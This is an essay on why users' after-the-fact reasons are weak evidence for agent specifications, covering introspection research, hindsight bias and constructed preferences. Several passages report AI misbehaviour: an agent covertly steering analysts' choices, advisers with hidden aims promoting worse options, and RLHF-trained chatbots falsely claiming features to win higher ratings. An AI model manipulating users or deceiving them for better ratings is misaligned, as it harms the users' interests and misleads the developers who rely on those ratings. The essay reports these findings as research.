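Nisbett and Wilson also ran a small study in a shop, where the task was closer to what a travel or shopping agent does. They asked passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four were identical, but 40 percent of people chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

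### The reply

Ericsson and Simon answered that the experimenters had asked the wrong question, because it required people to make inferences about processes they had never attended to. In the shock interview, for example, participants had not been wondering during the shocks why they tolerated more than average, so they had no memory to draw on when asked. "I was too worried about the shock" may well have been an accurate report of what was on their minds.

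Other critics questioned the experiments. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, pointed out that each participant sees only one condition, while the experimenter sees them all. A person who has taken the pill cannot know what they would have done without it. Smith and Miller also argued that Nisbett and Wilson's theory is hard to disprove, because they can explain any accurate report as a correct guess. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, offered another explanation for the stocking result. Shoppers who inspect identical items from left to right, comparing each with the last, may choose the final one because they looked at it last. If so, position affects the choice only through the order of the comparisons, and a shopper is right to say that it had no bearing on the quality of the stockings.

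These are good objections, but they don't justify relying on users' answers when an interviewer asks "why". Ericsson and Simon defend reports of thoughts but largely concede the criticism of reports about causes, and developers who want a specification mostly have to ask about causes. The objection about conditions also applies to users. The traveller saw one list of flights in one order, and is no better able than the shock participants to say how a different list would have affected the choice.

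Smith and Miller's complaint about lucky theories suggests testing whether people's reports of their own reasons beat a stranger's guesses, as they should if people have special knowledge of those reasons. Nisbett and Bellows (1977), in *Verbal Reports About Causal Influences on Social Judgments*, asked people to judge a job applicant from a file whose details varied, and then to say how much each detail had influenced them. For most of the judgments, these reports were close to the guesses of people who had never read a file, and had little to do with the details' real effects. The reports were more accurate for judgments of the applicant's intelligence, where people have good theories about what counts as evidence.

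A developer could run the same comparison by asking a stranger to write a specification for the traveller, knowing only that the traveller is flying from Boston to Lisbon on a budget. If the stranger's specification predicts the traveller's choices as well as one based on an hour-long interview, the interview hasn't improved the prediction. For flights, the two might perform about equally well, because the obvious causes of a choice are usually the real ones. Users may therefore give fairly accurate reasons for rejecting a flight without any insight into their own minds.

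### Choice blindness

In the experiments Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, the experimenters usually had to infer the real cause of a choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, found a way to ask people for reasons that could not be the real ones. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

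Participants noticed the switch at the time in about 13 percent of these trials. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to at most 26 percent. People with unlimited time to look detected more switches than those who had two or five seconds, but they still missed most of them. How alike the two faces looked made no difference.

People who didn't notice the switch explained why they had chosen the face in front of them. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually picked wasn't wearing any. Some people gave reasons that fitted the original face better, so they may have retained some trace of their real choice. But raters found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the explanations of switched and genuine choices were. An analyst who reads only the transcript therefore cannot identify invented reasons by how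 confident they sound.

The experimenter misled participants about what they had chosen, so these results don't show that people invent their reasons when nobody has tricked them. Participants may have looked for good points in the face they were holding because that was a sensible way to answer. Some may have noticed the deception and been too polite to say so. They also had little reason to care which of two strangers was more attractive.

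Later experiments address some of these doubts. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked 180 supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then sample their choice again and explain it. Trick jars let the experimenters swap the products, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of 140 people's answers to a political survey. People corrected about half of the reversals, a much better rate than for faces, perhaps because they cared more or had thought about the issues before.

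They accepted the rest, and their attitudes shifted towards the false answers. The shift was still present a week later, and was considerably larger among people who had to argue for the answers they thought were theirs. This is the more worrying finding for anyone building agents. If an agent's memory wrongly records that the traveller prefers early departures, and an interviewer reads this back and asks why, the traveller may explain that the airport is quieter at six in the morning and come away with a slight preference for early flights.

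A different kind of interview can help. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment with photographs, and participants without help noticed about a third of the switches. When a trained interviewer guided them through describing, moment by moment, how they had made a choice, they noticed 80 percent. The guidance may simply have helped them remember the face better, without showing that they knew why they liked it. Still, the result gives interviewers a reason to ask what happened, in order, before asking for an explanation.

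### Fifty analysts and an agent that took sides

In the experiments with stockings, faces and jam, people were asked about choices they had made alone. People who work with an agent also hear its opinions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how hearing those opinions affects professional judgment and people's later explanations. Anthropic, which makes the agent used in the trial, published the paper.

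Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that works out what causes what, took part in the trial. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that was deciding what to do with an advisory service for its members. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, farms had joined the service voluntarily, and the board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent. The analysts used Claude Code to estimate the gain, then recommended either offering the service to every farm or closing it.

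The analysis involved four decisions on which competent people could disagree. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in levels | Difference-in-differences (compare changes over time) |
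| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Close the service | Offer it to every farm |

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour in each row, including the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the researchers put this choice in hidden instructions that also told the agent to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

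On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative. Coin flips decided which option the agent favoured, so the merits of the options and the analysts' own tastes can't explain the difference.

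Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to overturn. KIberblick reports that in 77 percent of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and the estimated effect of its disagreement on switching was 53 points.

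The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. The side the agent took shifted it by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Herdagdelen and colleagues then checked whether the agent could have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier decisions. Using only the sides the agent had taken on those decisions, they could predict 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

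Afterwards the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated points the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

That last figure doesn't prove that the analysts were unaware of what had influenced them, because people asked to justify a choice will give good reasons for it. A statistician who defends difference-in-differences will naturally talk about trends in the data, even if they know perfectly well that the agent suggested the method. The researchers leave open whether people were persuaded or merely went along. If an argument persuaded someone, then repeating it is a true report of part of the cause. But the justification omits that the same person would probably have defended the opposite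 choice if the coin flip had gone the other way.

IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, although a study of 50 people could have missed a moderate difference. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a similar result from an older experiment, in which researchers gave experienced estate agents property listings with altered prices. The professionals relied on the listed price as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, but the professionals largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgment.

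Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge the trial's main limitations. They told the agent to take a side, so 86 percent is not an estimate of how often people follow an ordinary agent. They used one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and a little under a third had two years' professional experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

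Even when the researchers didn't assign the agent a side, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. But IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55 percent of analyses done without the agent and 6 percent of those done with it, so advising people to ignore an agent's suggestions would be a poor remedy.

### When the reasons come from the agent

The analysts' accounts in the trial were mostly accurate about what they had decided, but were poor evidence of why. This distinction matters to developers because interviews tend to blur it. Suppose a traveller spends twenty minutes planning a trip with an agent, which argues for a longer connection because winter delays are common in Frankfurt. The traveller books it. In the interview they say, correctly, that they chose a three-hour connection, and add that winter delays are common in Frankfurt. An analyst reviewing the interview writes "allow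 three hours for connections in winter" in the specification. The specification now presents the agent's opinion as the traveller's, and every later agent that reads it will treat it as an instruction.

Interviewing more users would not expose the problem. If most agents running the same model recommend the longer connection, most travellers will give the same reason for it, and analysts working from separate interviews will agree. A developer could easily mistake this agreement for strong evidence of a common preference. IT之家 reports that the researchers give a similar warning about research teams that all use one model and reach a false consensus.

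The trial involved judgments about statistics, where the analysts had little personal stake. Another experiment suggests that agents can also shift people's preferences in consumer and personal choices. As Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes, Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate their options before and after consulting an AI adviser. The choices included fitness trackers, weight-loss medication and how to handle a fight with a close friend. Some of the advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. They raised the odds of people preferring that option by roughly five to eight times, and in the financial scenarios preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points. In those scenarios, 87 percent of people called one of the misaligned advisers helpful and 79 percent the other, compared with 97.5 percent for the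 neutral one. Unlike the agent in Anthropic's trial, these advisers were trying to mislead, but a developer who saw only the helpfulness ratings would have had little cause for alarm.

The researchers could measure the shift because they had asked for ratings beforehand. Asking people afterwards what they used to think may not work. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' views on busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed the subject in small groups of like-minded people. The experimenters had planted one well-prepared student in each group to argue the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing now opposed it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. On average, the former supporters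 remembered having always opposed busing, and no student reported that the discussion had changed their mind. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their answers well.

A user who says "I've always preferred a longer connection" after a session with an agent may be sincere but mistaken, although an agent's suggestions about seat selection may not have the same effect as a determined classmate. The analysts' good memory for their decisions doesn't show that users will remember their earlier preferences, because it is easier to remember what one decided than what one thought before.

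The simplest precaution is to record what users want before the agent offers an opinion. Spending a few minutes going through a handful of itineraries with the traveller would be enough. Even "I don't mind" is a useful answer, because any firm view the traveller expresses later was then probably formed during the session. According to KIberblick, the researchers suggest something similar for agents, which could ask for the user's view first or make the best case for each option.

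Developers also have evidence that Maier and the others lacked, because an agent's log contains everything it told the user. An analyst can search it for each reason the user gives. If the remark about Frankfurt first appears in one of the agent's messages, the analyst should mark the preference as uncertain and test it with fresh choices, preferably without an agent. The preference may still be real, since people often adopt good advice and are glad of it later. A developer with enough users can also copy the trial by randomly varying which option the agent favours and comparing the specifications that come out of the interviews. Where the specifications change with the option the agent favoured, the users were repeating the agent.

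## Hindsight in retrospective reports and critiques

People usually criticise an agent's work after they have seen how it turned out, and knowing the outcome may change their account of what they wanted. A traveller who complains about Frankfurt after a night in the terminal knows things they didn't know when they typed the request. An agent's log can reveal which of a user's reasons came from the agent, but it is less help with this problem.

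Such changes may have four different causes, though people tend to call them all "hindsight". The traveller may have forgotten what they were thinking. They may now believe that the bad night was easier to foresee than it was, which is hindsight bias. They may judge the agent's decision more harshly because it ended badly, even if they know exactly how likely that was, which psychologists call outcome bias. Or they may mostly remember the trip's worst moment and its last one. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a screen recording helps people who have forgotten something but can't remove their knowledge of the outcome.

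### Forgetting

Forgetting seems to be the least serious of the four, at least in the short term. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) describes an experiment in which Guan and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they worked in silence, then asked them to recount their thoughts. In 88 percent of cases, what people mentioned matched what they had looked at. Another 9 percent of remarks inserted something extra into the sequence, and 3 percent concerned items the person had never looked at. In a study of ten people who had no recording to help them, McDonald and colleagues judged only 2.4 percent of retrospective remarks inaccurate. In a study by Ohnemus and Biers, people who had to wait 24 hours before reporting talked for as long as people who reported at once, and their remarks were as useful to designers.

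Eye tracking is a limited check, however, because it records where people look, not what they think. If the traveller glanced at "14h 05m" and later says "I thought that was far too long," the eye movements will fit the report even if the traveller didn't think so at the time. The delays in these studies were also short, whereas someone may book in March and fly in June.

### How the outcome changes a judgment

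*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes the bias as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that people felt before an event. In the classic demonstration, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003), students read a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who read only the account gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average. Those who read the same account with an added sentence saying that the British had won gave it an average of 57.2 percent.

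Fischhoff repeated this with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, and told many of the students about an outcome that hadn't happened. In all 24 comparisons, people who believed an outcome had occurred rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

He also asked how relevant each detail of the account was. One detail was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. The outcome may well also affect which details seem relevant to users who criticise an agent's log. If the traveller misses a two-hour connection, a line in the log about snow in the forecast will stand out, and they may write that the agent ignored an obvious warning. If they catch the second flight, they will probably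 skim past that line.

Asking people to ignore what they know does little to reduce hindsight bias. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as though they hadn't heard it. Their estimates still shifted by an average of 9.2 points, though the shift almost vanished for the British victory. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), his review of the field, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

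A related study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth comes closer to asking users what they used to want. In early 1972, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, they asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. These were predictions rather than preferences, so it is a guess that travellers would misremember their feelings about layovers in the same way. But a yes to "Did you care about the connection when you booked?" is weak evidence anyway, and probably weaker still if the layover went badly.

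Estimates of the size of hindsight bias vary widely. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures for the 1975 paper. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no reliable difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled every comparison. The other failure may not be independent, since its summary is nearly identical to theirs. Researchers have found the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and legal judgments, so it probably affects users of agents too, but these studies don't establish how much it would shift their critiques.

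Outcome bias can occur even when learning the result doesn't change anyone's estimate of the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8 percent of patients. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. They knew about the 8 percent in both versions, so they learned nothing new about the risk from his death. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to affect such ratings, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

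This result has replicated well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people online, who each read only one ending. Ratings for the success and failure endings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, much more than in the original study. Among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was still 0.64. The students in the original study had rated both endings, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. A user who rates an agent normally sees only one ending, like the people in the replication.

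Baron and Hershey found that the outcome of a rejected option can affect how people rate a decision. In one of their gambling cases, a man took a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, if the agent rejects a $410 flight that the airline later cancels, the traveller may credit the agent with good judgment, although it couldn't have known about the cancellation.

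### Peaks and endings

People who rate an agent in hindsight are often rating an experience that lasted for hours, and people's memories of such experiences leave a lot out. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, although it involved more pain in total.

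Kahneman and colleagues explained this by proposing that people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give its length very little weight. If so, the traveller might remember a sixteen-hour layover that finished with a shower and a quiet lounge more favourably than a fourteen-hour one spent entirely on a bench. A rating given at three in the morning will also differ from one given after a smooth landing in Lisbon. The developer can't learn much from either rating about whether nine hours would have been acceptable, and would do better to offer the traveller a choice between a nine-hour layover and a higher fare.

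Retrospective reports can also underrepresent the time users spend supervising. Someone who watches an agent for forty minutes, stops it from buying the wrong ticket and then sees it finish the task well may remember one fright and a good result. They will hardly recall the other thirty-nine minutes of mild boredom, even if boredom eventually makes them stop watching. Short ratings during the session would capture the boredom but would also interrupt the user.

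Whether a developer should correct for this depends on whether the agent's job is to give people what they will choose or to make their trips less unpleasant. The students misremembered how much pain they had felt, but those memories determined what they chose next. A specification based on remembered satisfaction could therefore predict a user's next booking quite well while steering them into longer layovers with nicer endings.

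### Reporting during the task or afterwards

Usability researchers have often compared reports that users give while working with reports they give afterward, and the differences are smaller than the problems with later reports would suggest.

In van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens (2003), *Retrospective vs. concurrent think-aloud protocols*, 40 students tried seven searches in a university library's online catalogue. Half thought aloud as they searched, and the other half worked in silence and then commented on a video of themselves.

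| Average per student | Concurrent | Retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found in total | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Found only by watching the student | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Found only from what the student said | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Found both ways | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Searches completed, out of 7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The two groups revealed nearly the same number of problems, but in different ways. Students who talked while searching seem to have made more mistakes because they were doing two things at once, and the observers counted those mistakes as problems with the catalogue. Almost everything these students said concerned trouble that an observer could already see. The students who commented afterwards had time to raise other problems. Van den Haak and colleagues ask how many of the extra problems in each group are false alarms, but they can't tell from their data.

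Hertzum combined 42 comparisons from 29 studies of this kind. In the table below, a positive number means a higher figure for retrospective reports. The difference in task success is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0.04 means about 4 percent higher. The other differences are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Comparisons | People | Pooled difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 16 | 520 | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.14 |
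| Time on the tasks | 9 | 270 | −0.43 | −0.64 to −0.21 |
| Total session time | 6 | 174 | 2.09 | −0.48 to 4.67 |
| Number of problems found | 14 | 416 | −0.07 | −0.52 to 0.37 |
| Share of remarks describing actions | 3 | 30 | −2.29 | −6.58 to 2.00 |
| Share explaining something or describing a problem | 4 | 90 | 1.27 | −1.31 to 3.85 |
| Share suggesting a change to the design | 4 | 90 | 2.78 | −5.18 to 10.75 |

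Only the interval for time on the tasks excludes zero. Hertzum still concludes that people probably explain more and suggest more when they report afterwards, because the estimates are large and a handful of small studies could easily miss a real effect. That conclusion is reasonable but not established. Two of the four studies found many more explanations in retrospective reports (44 percent of remarks versus 14 percent, and 50 percent versus 29 percent), and the other two found practically no difference.

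One of those two, by Ji and Rau, is the study that most resembles a session with an agent. Its 60 participants used a chatbot and either thought aloud during the chat or commented afterward while looking back over the chat history instead of a video. Explanations made up 32 percent of remarks in both groups, but suggestions were more common among people who thought aloud during the chat. Reading the history took far less time than watching a replay, so the retrospective session was no longer than the concurrent one. For a developer with hours of agent activity to review, a written log may be more practical than a video.

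Retrospective reporting can also distract or distress people. One participant quoted by Hertzum kept in mind during the task that they would have to recall it later. In a small study of frail, elderly users, researchers stopped three of the five retrospective sessions because participants found it stressful to watch their own mistakes. A traveller might find an agent's mistakes less stressful to watch, though perhaps not while waiting for a refund because of them.

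The main limitation for specifications is that these studies counted usability problems. According to Hertzum, none of the 29 studies checked whether anyone fixed those problems, let alone whether the reports predicted what users would choose later. The comparison does suggest using concurrent and retrospective remarks for different purposes. Concurrent remarks are better evidence of what the traveller had in mind while typing "cheapest". Retrospective remarks may contain more reasons, but the traveller gives them already knowing the outcome, and may misreport why they chose in any case.

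### When hindsight supplies information

Sometimes the outcome is the first accurate information the user receives. An agent might tell the traveller that the Frankfurt connection is "comfortable" when a fourteen-hour layover is in the log. The traveller's rating on the day of booking will be high, because it measures how good the agent made the trip sound.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this not only misleads developers but can also train an AI system to mislead users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a model so that it produces more of what people rate highly. People usually give those ratings at the end of a conversation, before they know whether the advice was good, so a model can raise its scores by making them optimistic.

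The argument turns on two ways of valuing a conversation. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as "the connection is comfortable", and let EU(s) be how well things will go for the user on average if s is true, given their preferences and what they do next. Then, in simplified form:

foresight value = the sum over all s of b(s) × EU(s)

hindsight value = the sum over all s of P(s) × EU(s)

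Here b(s) is the probability that the user assigns to s after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability assigned by a separate world model that has no access to what the agent told the user. Suppose a comfortable connection is worth 1 to the traveller and a miserable one −1. If the agent's description leaves the traveller 90 percent sure of comfort, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the world model puts the chance at 30 percent, the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. An agent can raise the foresight value with a rosier description, but it has to get the traveller onto a better flight to raise the hindsight value. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the world model makes mistakes, because the agent's description doesn't influence those mistakes.

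Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. During training, a larger language model simulated both the customer and the world. The researchers then tested two versions of a shopping chatbot on 200 people spread over ten scenarios. Each person got a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. They could ask the chatbot about features and prices before deciding whether to buy, and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

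| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

True utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price at which the person could have met the requirement, divided by the price they paid. The regret rate reflects how often buyers returned the product.

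The two chatbots look equally good on immediate ratings, so someone who used only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served people far better. In an example from Liang and colleagues' training runs, a model trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did, while a model trained on hindsight feedback said that none of the listed products did. Immediate ratings were correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot but not for the other. So an immediate rating can be informative, but only if the agent has been honest, which the user can't tell from the conversation.

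The study gives only limited support for the general advice to ask people later. Liang and colleagues assigned the requirements, so participants could learn in hindsight whether they had got an 8K television, but not whether they had ever wanted one. Participants gave their second rating right after learning the fact that defines true utility, so a close match between that rating and true utility is unsurprising. They also chose from prepared questions and read pre-generated chatbot answers. The chatbots had 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and a stronger model might mislead people in ways that a simple simulated outcome doesn't reveal.

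Luck also had almost no effect on whether a purchase turned out well. A television either had 8K resolution or it didn't, and the chatbot had access to the product's details, so a bad purchase usually meant bad advice. In the heart case, by contrast, 8 percent of patients died even when the decision was good. The hindsight ratings of the chatbots were fair largely because outcome bias had so little chance to distort them.

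Learning from outcomes may always slightly distort people's memories of what they thought before. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß et al., 2023) describes experiments in which people estimated values for various objects and then learned some of the true values. Their later estimates for new objects improved, but they also remembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. If trips work the same way, the traveller who spends a night in Frankfurt will judge layovers better afterwards but remember less accurately what they used to think of them.

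### When to show people the outcome

Whether a person should know the outcome depends on what the developer is asking them. To judge whether they wanted the result, users need to know what it was, including anything the agent left out or played down. To judge whether one of the agent's steps was reasonable, a reviewer should see only what the agent could have known at that step. If the developer wants to find out what the user wanted beforehand, knowing the outcome is a hindrance, and a note made before the trip is more useful than any later interview.

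Users may rate a bad decision highly because it turned out well. Suppose a traveller tells an agent that she has a meeting in Lisbon on Tuesday morning. To save $20, the agent books the last flight on Monday night with a 35-minute connection, although it had logged that about a third of passengers miss that connection. The first plane lands early, the traveller gets to the meeting, and she gives the agent five stars. The rating is correct if it measures only the result. But if an analyst concludes from it that short connections are fine, the next agent will take the same risk with another meeting. A reviewer who read the log only up to the moment of booking, and so didn't know the outcome, would have rejected the flight.

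Now suppose the agent pays $45 more for a two-hour connection, which about one passenger in a hundred misses. A storm closes the airport, and the traveller misses the meeting and leaves one star. The rating again correctly reflects an unwanted result. But the critique, "It should obviously have booked a nonstop flight," is the sort of remark hindsight bias and outcome bias would produce. The reviewer who had not seen the outcome would have approved this booking.

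A developer who compared these agents by hindsight ratings would prefer the reckless one. Immediate ratings might be no better, because a traveller who hasn't read the log sees only that one agent was cheaper. Changing when users give ratings doesn't solve the problem unless someone also checks what the agent knew.

The traveller may still have learned something from the storm. Perhaps they had never missed an important meeting before and now realise they would pay $200 to make that less likely. This is a real preference, and it belongs in the specification with a note that it dates from after the trip. To keep it separate from the complaint, an interviewer can ask the traveller how bad it was to miss the meeting, and ask someone who doesn't know what happened whether two hours was a sensible margin.

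That second person won't share all the traveller's preferences, so they need both the log and the note from before the trip. If only the traveller is available, the interviewer could show them the original search results again and ask which flight they would pick for a similar meeting next month. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* suggests that reconstructing a past perspective might help where warnings don't, though the traveller will still remember the storm.

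Baron and Hershey describe two cases in which it is reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome, and both apply to agents. In the first, someone who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad outcome as a sign of a bad decision. This applies to a traveller who can't see the agent's log, but much less to a developer who can. In the second, the same kind of decision is made many times, so people can learn the odds from the outcomes. One missed connection is very weak evidence that a two-hour margin is too short. But if thirty in a hundred travellers with that margin miss their connection, the agent's estimate of one in a hundred was wrong, and the developer should change how it books connections, even if each booking looked reasonable at the time.

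## Critiques of agent work, and standards that form during judging

Hiding the outcome from a reviewer guards against hindsight bias, but the reviewer may not yet have a standard to judge by. The traveller may have made up the four-hour limit on layovers while writing the critique. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often work out a preference on the spot when a choice is complex or unfamiliar, and that the result depends partly on how someone asks them.

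### A casino experiment

If people simply looked up their preferences, every fair way of asking would produce the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, tested this in a Las Vegas casino, with a professional dealer, a roulette wheel and the players' own money. Forty-four people played the game through at least once, which took between one and four hours. They began by choosing between pairs of bets such as this one:

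| Bet | Chance of winning | Chips won | Chips lost otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 | 24 | +9 |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 | 5 | +9 |

Later, they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it back to the dealer. Under the rules, they could not gain by naming a false price.

Someone who prefers the safer bet should also ask more for it. Across ten pairs of favourable bets, players chose the safer one 229 times, but in 185 of those cases (81 percent) the same player later put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite mismatch occurred in only 25 of 255 cases. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who name a price start from the number of chips they could win and don't adjust it downwards enough. Choosing between two bets doesn't require an answer in chips, so the size of the prize has less influence. In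 a later experiment that Slovic describes, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when researchers replaced some of the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

Careless answers can't explain all of this. After another experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic questioned a student who had three times chosen a near-certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600. He had also priced each bet three times, valuing the near-certain bet at 400 every time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Both methods gave fairly consistent answers when repeated, but he chose the near-certain bet and put a higher price on the long shot.

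If the traveller's preferences work like this, a critique records how they judged one itinerary in response to one particular question. How well it predicts their later choices may depend on the form of that question. Slovic reports a study in which 67 percent of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over a cheaper one. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the one that saved more lives. "What is the most you would pay to avoid Frankfurt?" also requires the traveller to fill in a figure. An agent that has to pick between flights may learn more from a critique that compares two flights.

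Slovic cites a proposal that people who survey the public about environmental values should work like architects, helping respondents build a defensible opinion, rather than like archaeologists uncovering one that already exists. An interviewer could do this for the traveller by laying out what they would give up for shorter layovers. But Slovic also relays a philosopher's warning that doctors, who help form their patients' preferences, have to avoid dominating those patients. An agent that explains its work while asking for a critique is in much the same position.

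### Turning critiques into specifications

Computer scientists have been turning critiques into specifications for decades. In a critique-based recommender system, the user reacts to an example instead of filling in a form. The system shows a flight, the user says "like this, but with a shorter layover," and the system looks for the most similar flight that fixes the complaint, repeating the process until the user accepts one. The method suits people who can't list their criteria in advance but can tell what is wrong with a flight they are shown.

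Each reaction also narrows down how the user trades one feature against another. Suppose the traveller rejects a $410 flight with a fourteen-hour layover and accepts a $455 flight with a two-hour connection. If only price and waiting time matter, the traveller has paid $45 to save twelve hours, so an hour is worth at least $3.75 to them. If they then turn down a $600 nonstop flight, saving the last two hours was not worth another $145, so an hour is worth at most $72.50. That range is still wide, and an agent would need several more critiques before it could book with confidence.

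When a user says "like this", the system also has to guess which features of the example they want to keep. If people form their preferences during the exchange, the first flight they see may affect what they end up wanting.

Developers who evaluate language models more often use written criteria. A person or another model checks each output against statements such as "mentions the length of every layover." People can use the same list to instruct an agent and to check its work, which makes it an attractive form of specification. But users have to write the list, and they may not know what belongs on it until they have seen some outputs.

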